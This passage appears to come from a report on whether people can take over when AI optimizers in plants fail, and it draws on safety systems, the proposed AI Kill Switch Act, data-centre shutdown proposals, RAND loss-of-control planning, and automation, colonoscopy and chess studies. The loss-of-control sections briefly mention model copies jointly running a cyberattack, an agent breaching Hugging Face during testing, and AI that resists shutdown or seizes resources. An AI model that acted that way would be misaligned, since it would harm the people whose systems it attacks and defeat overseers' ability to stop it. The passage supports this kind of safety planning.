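- If no such response is possible and the costs of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

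The rule on fast failures exists because they give no warning through earlier changes in the plant. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand a moment before would know nothing that helped. The problem is therefore not deskilling, and more practice would not solve it.

When failures develop somewhat more slowly, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. This takes frequent simulator practice, and the trainers must understand the plant's failures well enough to be sure the drills cover every category of failure. If the response requires more steps than a person can complete in time, Bainbridge would automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator.

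The rule is harder to apply to processes that have to keep going. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something must keep stable.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an operator needs one minute to notice an alarm, 20 minutes to understand the state of the process and one minute to act. Of three processes, one will reach its limit 4 hours after the first sign of trouble, another after 10 minutes and the third after 3 seconds. In this simplified case, she can prevent the harm at any time until the process reaches its limit.

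In the 4-hour process, she understands the situation after 21 minutes and has more than three and a half hours left. She can take over if she has the skill, phone someone who does, or stop the process.

In the 10-minute process, the operator would still be working out what was wrong when the plant reached its limit. She would not have time for an informed takeover, or for a halt that waits for a diagnosis. But if a written rule requires her to press the stop button whenever a certain alarm sounds, her part takes two minutes.

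She could also use those two minutes for a practised response that slows the process down, such as cutting the feed. Eight minutes then remain at the original speed. If the process now approaches its limit at a fraction r of that speed, she has:

time left = 8 minutes ÷ r

She needs 20 minutes to understand the problem, so r can be at most 0.4. If she cuts the speed to a quarter, she has 32 minutes, which leaves 12 to act once she understands it.

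No person can help in the 3-second process. A sensor, a logic unit and a valve must together finish the job within three seconds. If the valve alone takes five seconds, the engineers need a faster valve or a process that changes more slowly. If they can find neither and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant.

If stopping is itself dangerous, the choices narrow:

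| Time to the limit | Stopping is safe | Stopping is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Takeover, manual halt or automatic halt | Takeover by a skilled person, or automatic stabilization |
| 10 minutes | Automatic halt, or manual halt on a fixed rule | Automatic stabilization, or a practised response that buys time for a takeover |
| 3 seconds | Automatic halt | Automatic stabilization; if that is impossible and failure is unacceptable, do not build |

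In the right-hand column, skill is needed again. The owner of the 10-minute process needs either a rule-based controller that can hold the plant steady or an operator who can do so.

An optimizer can also shorten the time available to respond. Suppose it halves the distance between normal pressure and the limit, so that pressure reaches the limit in 5 minutes instead of 10. Pressing the button on a fixed rule still works. But after two minutes only three remain, and a practised response would have to cut the rate of pressure change to 15% or less to give the operator her 20 minutes. Engineers have to redo this calculation whenever they widen the optimizer's permitted operating range.

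### Stopping a plant independently of its optimizer

In process plants, the safety instrumented system automatically halts the process. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. The British regulator, HSE, lists the second edition among the standards on its *Functional safety* page.

Suppose the pressure in a distillation column is rising. A sensor that the optimizer does not use sends its reading to a separate logic unit. When the reading passes a fixed limit, the logic unit cuts the power to the steam valve, and a spring closes it. Because the valve closes whenever it loses power, a broken cable also stops the steam. Some systems use three sensors and act when two readings pass the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop.

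The standard requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The plant also needs a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without the logic unit. Once the safety system has brought the process to a safe state, it must keep the process there until someone triggers a reset. The last two requirements apply unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. If designers follow all three, a faulty optimizer cannot block or undo the halt.

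Automatic systems can also be far more reliable than people. According to HSE, an operator usually fails one time in ten, and exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training can at best reduce that to one in a hundred. An automatic safety function at the third of the standard's four reliability levels fails less than once in every thousand times the plant needs it.

By contrast, the standard lets an owner claim little safety benefit from a sophisticated controller. Unless the ordinary control system meets the safety standard, designers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The Yokkaichi column's owner reports on four years, or about 35,000 hours, and even a perfect record of that length would not justify assuming a lower rate.

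How often accidents happen also depends on how often the plant needs its safety system:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

If the plant needs its protective system once every ten years and that system fails one time in a hundred, there will be about one accident every 1,000 years. If an optimizer runs the plant so close to a limit that it needs the protective system every year, there will be about one every 100 years. HSE therefore wants ordinary controls designed so that their failures do not require the protective system more often than its designers expected. It regards direct process control by a learning system as "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

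Like the optimizer, a safety system responds only to limits that somebody has written down. Some shutdowns also require continued action. HSE distinguishes passive measures, such as cutting the power, from active ones that must keep running, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. Active measures need electricity, water or other supplies, which may fail in the same emergency. The standard notes that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process.

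Safe states can conflict. If several units release gas to the same flare, the burner that disposes of it, each release may be safe on its own, but together they can overload the flare. Designers have to identify such combinations in advance, so they need separate evidence that a halted process ends up safe.

### Replacing an AI model with an older one

One proposal for general-purpose AI resembles a plant's return to rule-based control. When a provider no longer trusts a model, it would notify customers and immediately route their requests to an older, weaker model it does trust.

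Suppose a provider receives credible reports that copies of its newest model are working together on a cyberattack. Some customers are using the same model to defend their networks. The provider switches them to the previous model, with prompts adapted to suit it, and the customers put human security experts on call. The provider restores the newer model once it has analysed the threat and fixed the problem. Regulators could require providers to plan and test such switches, much as hospitals must have backup power.

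Here the provider triggers the halt, and only the distrusted model stops. Customers' work continues, which should make the provider more willing to act on a suspicion. But the plan assumes that the older model is trustworthy, which its age alone does not guarantee, and that it can carry on from the state the newer one left. The second assumption seems plausible for answering customers' questions, because each request is largely separate. It is much less plausible if an AI agent has spent ten hours restructuring a company's software in a way the older model could not have managed, because the older model then has the same problem as the operator at the column.

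### A shutdown order from the government

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would let the government order a halt to AI systems. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

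Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

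If a company took the full 15 days, an order would come far too late for any of the three processes in the worked example. For fast failures, the bill's useful part is its requirement that companies have a working switch, which they could use themselves. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began during such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

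MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down entirely, and a duty to preserve records for investigators. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work that depends on a model could be disrupted overnight. Anyone who orders a shutdown is therefore assuming that customers can manage without the model or have arranged a substitute.

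### Shutting down data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a worldwide "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The term covers the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development and deployment. Governments would build the switch together and decide when to use it. The resulting moratorium would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think work could resume without catastrophic risk.

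According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), authorities would need to know where the advanced chips are and be able to monitor them or turn them off. Some of the tools for this, such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and controlling chips at the data centre, face no technical obstacle. Others, including chips that report their own location or enforce usage rules through built-in hardware, have no working prototypes.

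Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI in an emergency if it is confined to data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers, a shutdown may not be technically possible. The last resorts they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Measures like these could cause much of the harm that a shutdown is supposed to prevent.

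They also recognise that AI could set off cascading failures in power grids, supply chains and stock markets, and recommend fail-safe mechanisms for those systems (stock exchanges already have trading halts). In effect, whoever runs the infrastructure becomes responsible for the state a shutdown leaves behind. An emergency shutdown would be much safer if these operators had put the mechanisms in place beforehand.

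### Emergency response to loss of control

Someone also has to decide that an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A plant's safety system has a clear threshold because its designers had to choose the value at which it acts.

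The RAND report recommends that AI developers set rules for escalating an incident, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. It also recommends that governments agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control and consider requiring companies to report incidents. Developers would act first under this plan, but nobody has settled when a government should step in. Governments have at least begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a "robot insurgency".

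Containment depends on the AI not yet controlling much. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A system that resisted shutdown would be even harder to contain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He calls for immediate investment in resilience for the impossible cases, to limit what an AI could attack.

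## How well people take over after long periods of automation

Researchers have tried to measure the two losses Bainbridge predicted: loss of skill and loss of awareness of what the process is currently doing. Skill fades over months or years, but a person can lose track of a process within a single shift. Most experiments study losing track, because few researchers can run simulator studies on the same volunteers for years.

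### Losing an automatic aid in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, volunteers learn to run a simulated process and then work for a while with an automatic aid, which might find faults or suggest repairs. The aid then breaks down without warning, and the volunteers have to do the task themselves. The researchers compare people who had a lot of help with people who had little.

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much the machine helps. It increases when the machine does more of a given step or takes on later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

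In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write, which pooled the results of 18 experiments. The more the automation did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed once it failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

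The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time people took to identify a fault or how far a value strayed from its target. To combine them, the meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment, ranked the results, and compared the two orders with a measure called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

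Suppose an experiment compares no automation, some automation and a lot, which gives three pairs of conditions. If people take over less well at the higher level of automation in all three pairs, tau is −1. If they take over better at the higher level in one pair, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33.

For routine performance, tau averaged +0.51 over 16 experiments. For takeovers it averaged −0.34 over only nine experiments, and in five of those nine, takeovers got worse with more automation. The takeover average was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A value of −1 could mean that people were slightly slower without the aid or that they failed altogether, so a plant owner can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how often a takeover would go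 wrong.

Similar experiments can also give very different results. Lorenz and colleagues published two in 2002, and tau for takeovers was −0.33 in one and +0.33 in the other. Manzey and colleagues (2012) asked people to keep the values of a changing process on target and found a strong trade-off, with a tau of −0.82 for takeovers.

The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that compared the two, tau for takeovers was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments, both done with students by Manzey's group.

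If the pattern is real, operators at Yokkaichi may have been less involved than it seems during the six months when they typed in the AI's recommended settings, because the AI had already chosen the settings. An AI that only analysed the column and left the choice to the operators might have kept them better prepared to take over, though it would probably have saved less steam.

### Licensed nuclear operators

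The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant's control room. Eight crews worked through realistic procedures by hand and at three levels of computer support. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would decline.

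Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the computer that supported the crews kept working, so nobody had to take over from broken automation. Jamieson and Skraaning could fairly answer that operators often have to deal with plant faults while the automation works as designed, but that doesn't address cases where the optimizer itself fails and an operator has to take over.

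The reply also questioned the experiment's measure of awareness, which had crews rate how important various readings were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed.

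Eight crews is also a small sample for showing that an effect is absent. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two levels of automation with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The study could easily have missed a smaller loss, even one that mattered for safety. Because every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, crews may also have expected the fault after the first scenario. Wickens and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether the effect exists in nuclear control rooms.

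An older experiment, from 2009 at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, comes closer to a takeover from a machine that runs the whole process. The automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators supported it when systems failed. They were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed this experiment along with three other nuclear simulator studies.

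The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening. They looked for poor performance and low awareness, reviewed video and interviews, and had an expert press a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

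This is encouraging for those who think operators can take over, since even if all 17 cases had been real, operators would have kept track about 88% of the time. But the study was an exploratory search for bad episodes and did not compare crews that had more automation with crews that had less, so the result depends heavily on what the experts counted as losing track. The automation was also starting up the plant, a standard operation with presumably well-known steps.

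A third study in the same set, from 2002, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people handled failures. It's less clear whom the study tested, because Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one passage as mostly engineers, who worked alone, and in another as licensed operators.

Other nuclear experiments have had different results for awareness. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed well and had less mental work to do, but they were less aware of the situation.

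### Why students and professionals may differ

When the aid fails, a student in an experiment has little to rely on beyond what the researchers have just taught about the simulated process. A licensed crew has years of knowledge, written procedures and colleagues who can spot a mistake, so it can return to a way of working that it knows well. This would explain why automation seems to harm performance more in the laboratory than in the nuclear simulators.

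Expertise helps people take over only if they have kept it up, and nuclear operators are required to do so. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator required plants to have simulators for operating tests and for the training that operators need to stay qualified. Results from nuclear crews are therefore close to a best case. Operators at a chemical plant where nobody has run the unit by hand since the AI arrived would probably do worse.

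Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should not use results from simple tasks to predict what will happen in complex ones. One of their reanalyses supports this: experts had classified six realistic nuclear scenarios by how automated they were, but when Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from technical records, they could justify almost any ranking. A real plant has interlocks, controllers and automatic programs all acting at once, so it may not be clear what "more automation" means there.

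If they are right, their argument also limits what their own results can show. How well a nuclear crew works through a test procedure would then be a poor guide to how well an operator could rescue a distillation column from a learned optimizer.

Some evidence indicates that the gap between novices and experts is smaller than this suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. It reports that the fourth experiment further validated the earlier findings. But people who do ordinary tasks equally well may still differ a lot in how they handle unexpected events.

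Experiments can also make takeover look easier than it is. Volunteers usually face several failures in one session. They often miss the first, then watch more closely and miss fewer of the later ones. An operator whose automation almost never fails may work for years before seeing a failure. Professionals have this problem too, and Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often name loss of awareness as a possible cause. These reports cannot show how often takeovers fail, because they usually leave out the successful ones.

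### What doctors find after working with AI

Few of these experiments can show how skill changes over months of real work. The best-known recent evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the camera's picture during the procedure and mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

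They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| | Before AI was introduced | After AI was introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
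| Colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

If the rate had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later colonoscopies instead of 145. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The researchers had not expected such a large fall. In remarks published in The Hospitalist, they pointed out that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the decrease appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. If AI caused the decrease, even highly experienced doctors can begin to lose skill within months.

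The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after, so other factors could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists several things that could have changed, including the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends. Three months of data on each side, from one country, is too little to rule these out.

The researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. Chance alone can produce that pattern, because a centre that happened to do unusually well in the first three months would tend to drop back in the next three, whether or not it had bought an AI system. Chance would not easily explain a fall in the average across all the centres, but it does make the pattern weaker evidence that AI harms the best performers most.

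It is also unclear whether the doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or only searched less carefully. The researchers spoke of a change in behaviour. Doctors used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may search the screen less carefully when it is off. A warning or a checklist might quickly restore careful searching, but doctors who had become worse at recognising adenomas would need to practise again.

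AI might improve doctors' ability to spot growths by pointing out ones they would have missed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues set up a prospective trial to study whether AI improves or weakens this skill among doctors with different levels of experience (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They planned the comparison before collecting the data, which makes it easier to keep other changes from distorting the result.

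The Polish result is a warning for plant owners. The AI only marked spots on a screen, while the doctors still moved the camera, decided what to do, and did some colonoscopies without AI. Operators at Yokkaichi have presumably had far less practice than those doctors since the AI took over. The comparison is loose, though, because spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from steadying a column, and the two may decline at different rates.

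Evidence from other professions is weaker, and some of the evidence on programmers is self-reported. People may misjudge how well they would work without help, so a better test would be to switch off the AI and give experienced programmers a task they used to manage on their own.

### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of operators taking over from a learned optimizer, in a plant or a high-fidelity simulator. The nearest substitute is the 2009 start-up experiment, though its automation was not a learned optimizer. HFES's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page statement from an American human factors research society, does recommend testing the human and the AI together and providing a safe fallback state.

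The evidence is mixed on how well people take over when a process stays in familiar conditions. Novices tend to do worse after a machine has made their decisions for them, though results vary between experiments. Professional crews have done better in realistic simulators, but these studies were small and their participants were required to keep practising. A plan to have trained operators take over in familiar conditions is therefore reasonable if the owner tests it regularly, but it is risky to assume that experienced staff will cope.

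We can't tell from these studies how well people take over when the optimizer has moved the process into unfamiliar conditions. In the takeover experiments, people generally returned to a task they had already learned to do by hand. The Polish doctors were also looking for the same kinds of growths as before. The researchers varied how much help people had, or how recently they had worked alone, but kept the task familiar.

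A test on a distillation column simulator could separate the effect of too little practice from the effect of unfamiliar settings. Two groups of operators would practise running the column by hand, and two would only watch the optimizer run it. One group of each kind would then take over at settings operators have always used, and the other at settings only the optimizer has used.

| | Familiar settings | Settings only the optimizer has used |
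|---|---|---|
| Operators who practise by hand | Shows what skilled people can do | Shows whether ordinary skill carries over |
| Operators who only watch | Shows the effect of lost practice | Shows both difficulties together |

Existing research covers only the first column of the table. If practised operators did well at familiar settings but badly at new ones, drills at the familiar settings would make them seem better prepared than they are, and plants would need to train them at the settings the optimizer uses. If they did about equally well at both, unfamiliar settings would be much less of a worry, and owners could concentrate on keeping people in practice.

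The operators' performance would depend partly on how much time they had to learn the new settings or restore the old ones. The experiment should therefore record both whether they recovered the column within the time limit and how well they were controlling it by the end.

A company that trained its optimizer on a simulator already has much of the equipment for such an experiment. Researchers can study part of the problem more cheaply with chess and Go, by asking a person to play on from a position that a superhuman program has reached.

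## Whether people can continue from positions reached by superhuman game engines

The best chess-playing programs, called engines, play far better than any person, and they can score any position. Researchers can set up the same position repeatedly and have players of different strengths finish the game, but they can restage a plant emergency only on a simulator.

Chess players often play a move an engine recommends and then cannot follow it up, as Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. The move may be the best on the board, but only for a player who finds the later moves that make it work.

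### A position's value depends on who plays on

The value of a position is the average score that players get from it, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. That average depends on who plays the rest of the game. In a hypothetical example, an engine can steer the game into one of two positions. Position A is a winning attack that fails after a single inexact move. Position B is quiet, with a small, lasting advantage.

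| | Value if the engine continues | Value if a person continues |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| State B | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Suppose there is a chance p that the person has to take over at this point and finish the game. The average results are:

value of A = 0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.30 × p = 0.95 − 0.65p

value of B = 0.90 × (1 − p) + 0.80 × p = 0.90 − 0.10p

B is better when 0.90 − 0.10p > 0.95 − 0.65p, which simplifies to 0.55p > 0.05, or p > 1/11, so the engine should choose B once the chance of a handover exceeds about 9%. If its developers trained it only to win games it finishes itself, it in effect treats p as zero and always chooses A.

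The threshold depends on how large the possible loss is relative to the gain. Here the engine gains 0.05 from A and the person loses 0.50, ten times as much, so the threshold is 1 in 11. If the loss from a failed takeover were 1,000 times the gain from the riskier state, the threshold would be 1 in 1,001. It might therefore be worth giving up some efficiency even in a plant whose optimizer rarely fails.

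Averages can also hide the problem. With a 1% chance of a handover, A has the higher average value, about 0.94 against 0.90, but anyone who has to take over still faces an expected value of 0.30. A plant owner who relies on human fallback may therefore prefer to set a fixed minimum and let the optimizer enter only states from which an operator would do at least that well.

### People who play on after an engine's move

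Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested this with people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). They trained a program on 256 million positions from online games to predict a player's next move and the game's result, based on the player's rating, which measures playing strength. The program could then pick the move with the best prospects if a person of that strength played on. They compared it with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which picks the move with the best prospects if both sides play almost perfectly.

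The 20 volunteers, recruited through local chess clubs, had ratings between 800 and 2400. Each game started just after Stockfish's move, a move picked for a human successor, or a move that represented ordinary human play. The volunteer then finished the game against a program that imitated a player of similar strength, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

Players completed 600 games. Those rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for a human successor than after Stockfish's move, and the gap was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings. The strongest players did equally well after either move, although the model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points for them too.

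The gaps were large because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their model predicted large gaps. When they simulated games from 500,000 random positions, the difference was only about 0.3 to 2.5 points. So an engine's move usually leaves a person about as well off as the alternative, and the danger seems to lie in a small share of positions. A plant owner would need to find the equivalent states in the plant, because a test of average performance would hardly reveal them.

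The result for strong players gives some support to the view that trained people can take over, since skill seems to have made the engine's positions playable. But only seven volunteers were rated above 2000, and they played about 70 games after each kind of move, too few to rule out a difference of ten points. The engine had also made only one move, in a game people had played until then. A learned optimizer that has run a column for months has had far longer to move it away from conditions people know.

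Narayanan and colleagues also simulated games in which the program stepped in repeatedly. For players rated 800, moves picked for a human successor worked better than Stockfish's even when the program made up to half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, they worked better only when the program made no more than about one move in twenty. This fits the algebra above, because an engine that steps in often is more likely to follow up its own move.

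### Engines designed for a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues tried to build engines that a much weaker player could take over from at any moment. They tested these engines in a tag-team game in which each team had a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin flip before every move decided which of the two would play. The partners could not consult each other.

The weak partner on both teams was Maia 1100, a program that imitates people rated 1100, who are weaker than about four in five players on the website that supplied the games. The opposing team's strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela played at a superhuman level, with a rating of about 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to compete with it:

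- The look-ahead engine considers all four ways the next two coin flips can fall. It predicts what each player would do and picks the move with the best average prospects.
- Maia with search explores future moves using only Maia's own predictions, so it expects human-like play from everyone.
- The retrained Leela is Leela after further training on tag-team games, from a set of 10,000.

The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. In the last row, Maia 1100 replaced the strong engine.

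| Engine | Tag team, against Leela's team | Alone, against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three new engines beat Leela's team, though Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. Maia 1100 is also weaker than Leela and so more like the engines' partner, but it did not do well, so being weaker does not by itself explain the new engines' wins.

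The look-ahead engine played slightly weaker moves than Leela, but they helped its partner play better. Its average move lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, against 1.16 for Leela's. Its partner's average move lost 3.37 points, against 4.21 for Leela's partner, even though both partners were the same program. With all three engines, the gap between the partners was widest in winning positions, where a weak player has the most to lose.

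The engine can gain this advantage by leaving its partner in positions the partner can handle, or by setting traps for the weak player on the other team. Only the first matters for takeover, because a plant has no opposing team. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one version of the look-ahead engine that only helped its partner and another that only tricked the opponent. The helping version scored 57.0% and the tricking version 62.5%. The relevant result for takeover is therefore 57.0%, seven points better than an even match, rather than the full engine's 66.5%.

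The retrained Leela did not improve its partner's next move any more than ordinary Leela did, so a winning score in this game does not prove that an engine hands over well. But the retrained Leela and Maia with search did help their partners more gradually. Their partners made better moves than ordinary Leela's partner even when neither strong engine had just played, apparently because the engines had steered the game into more suitable positions. The equivalent at a plant might be an optimizer that stays within conditions its operators can manage.

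The engine's score also depends on its partner. The look-ahead engine designed for Maia 1100 scored 53.0% with a partner that imitated players rated 1900. Hamade and colleagues then paired look-ahead engines with imitations of 23 individual players, giving each engine only a general model of players with a similar rating, and the median score was 53.3%. But the engine designed for Maia scored a losing 44.0% when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia 1100 but had a very different style. If the same holds for plants, an optimizer designed to hand over to one operator might work badly for an equally skilled colleague.

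These partners were all programs, and Hamade and colleagues name tests with human players as a natural next step. Takeovers in their game are also short. With a fair coin, the weak partner makes on average two of its team's moves in a row before the strong engine returns, whereas the operator at the column may have to run it herself for the rest of her shift.

### Changing roles during a game

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied 21 club players who shared control of a chess game with a program. They played hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Before each turn, the player decided which role to take.

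They changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Stockfish's estimate of the expected loss from a move was about 29% higher on those turns than on turns when they kept the same role. This might mean that people play worse just after their part of the job changes. But they may also have switched because they were already in difficulty, and some said they let the program pick the piece when they had too many options. Positions before a switch did not differ significantly from others on one measure of how critical they were, though a position can be confusing in other ways.

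The program imitated players rated 1500, so nobody had to make sense of superhuman play. Even so, several players struggled to work out the reasons for its moves, and one became convinced it was playing badly on purpose.

### Human and engine teams

A person who works with an engine throughout a game might be better prepared to continue from its positions than someone who takes over suddenly. For a while, teams of a person and an engine were the strongest players in the world. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that people and engines could enter separately or together. These teams consistently won, even though engines alone were already superhuman.

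*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in ordinary chess tournaments, in tournaments for teams of humans and engines, and in tournaments where engines played alone after people had selected and tuned them. Once engines were involved, people's own playing strength was no longer associated with better results. Their results depended instead on their skill in working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to their chess skill. An operator could likewise become very good at supervising an optimizer without being able to run the plant when it fails.

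Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams with chess programs, pairing a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 with a version of Leela of similar strength. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a third program chose between their suggestions. Playing alone against another engine, Maia scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35.

With Stockfish choosing, the team scored no more than 0.50, although at its deepest setting Stockfish would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it was too strong for the job, because its scores describe what happens if Stockfish plays the moves that follow, and here the weaker partners played them. A program that had not been taught chess did better, scoring 0.54, after learning from game results which partner to choose in which positions.

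The benefit of teamwork shrank as the team's Leela became stronger. In the most unequal teams, neither Stockfish nor the trained program could choose well enough for the team to beat Leela playing alone. Only an idealized chooser, which could simulate how both partners and the opponent would play, still gained from the weaker partner's suggestions.

In correspondence chess, where games can last for years and players are allowed to use engines, people have also found it harder to add anything to the engines' analysis. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) writes that he used to beat opponents by researching positions more thoroughly than they did. In one game, he found a winning endgame that engines of the time could not find. Since neural network engines came into use, strong events have regularly ended with every game drawn.

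Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. The final of the 33rd ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and ten players shared the title. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), all ten wins resulted from one player's death. So many draws suggest that no player could add enough to an engine's play to win. But we cannot tell from the draws whether people made the engines' play worse, because two near-perfect players would usually draw anyway.

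Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, give a stricter test of whether a team is worth having:

synergy = team's result − the better of the person's and the engine's results alone

A person working with an engine can do much better than the person alone but still worse than the engine alone, which is called negative synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a meta-analysis in which AI improved people's performance on average, but people and AI together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. They accept that a person can easily spoil the decisions of a far stronger engine, but think people can remain useful at a higher level, by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. A takeover is one of those exceptions, but it requires the person to make the individual decisions again, without the engine.

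### Learning from superhuman programs

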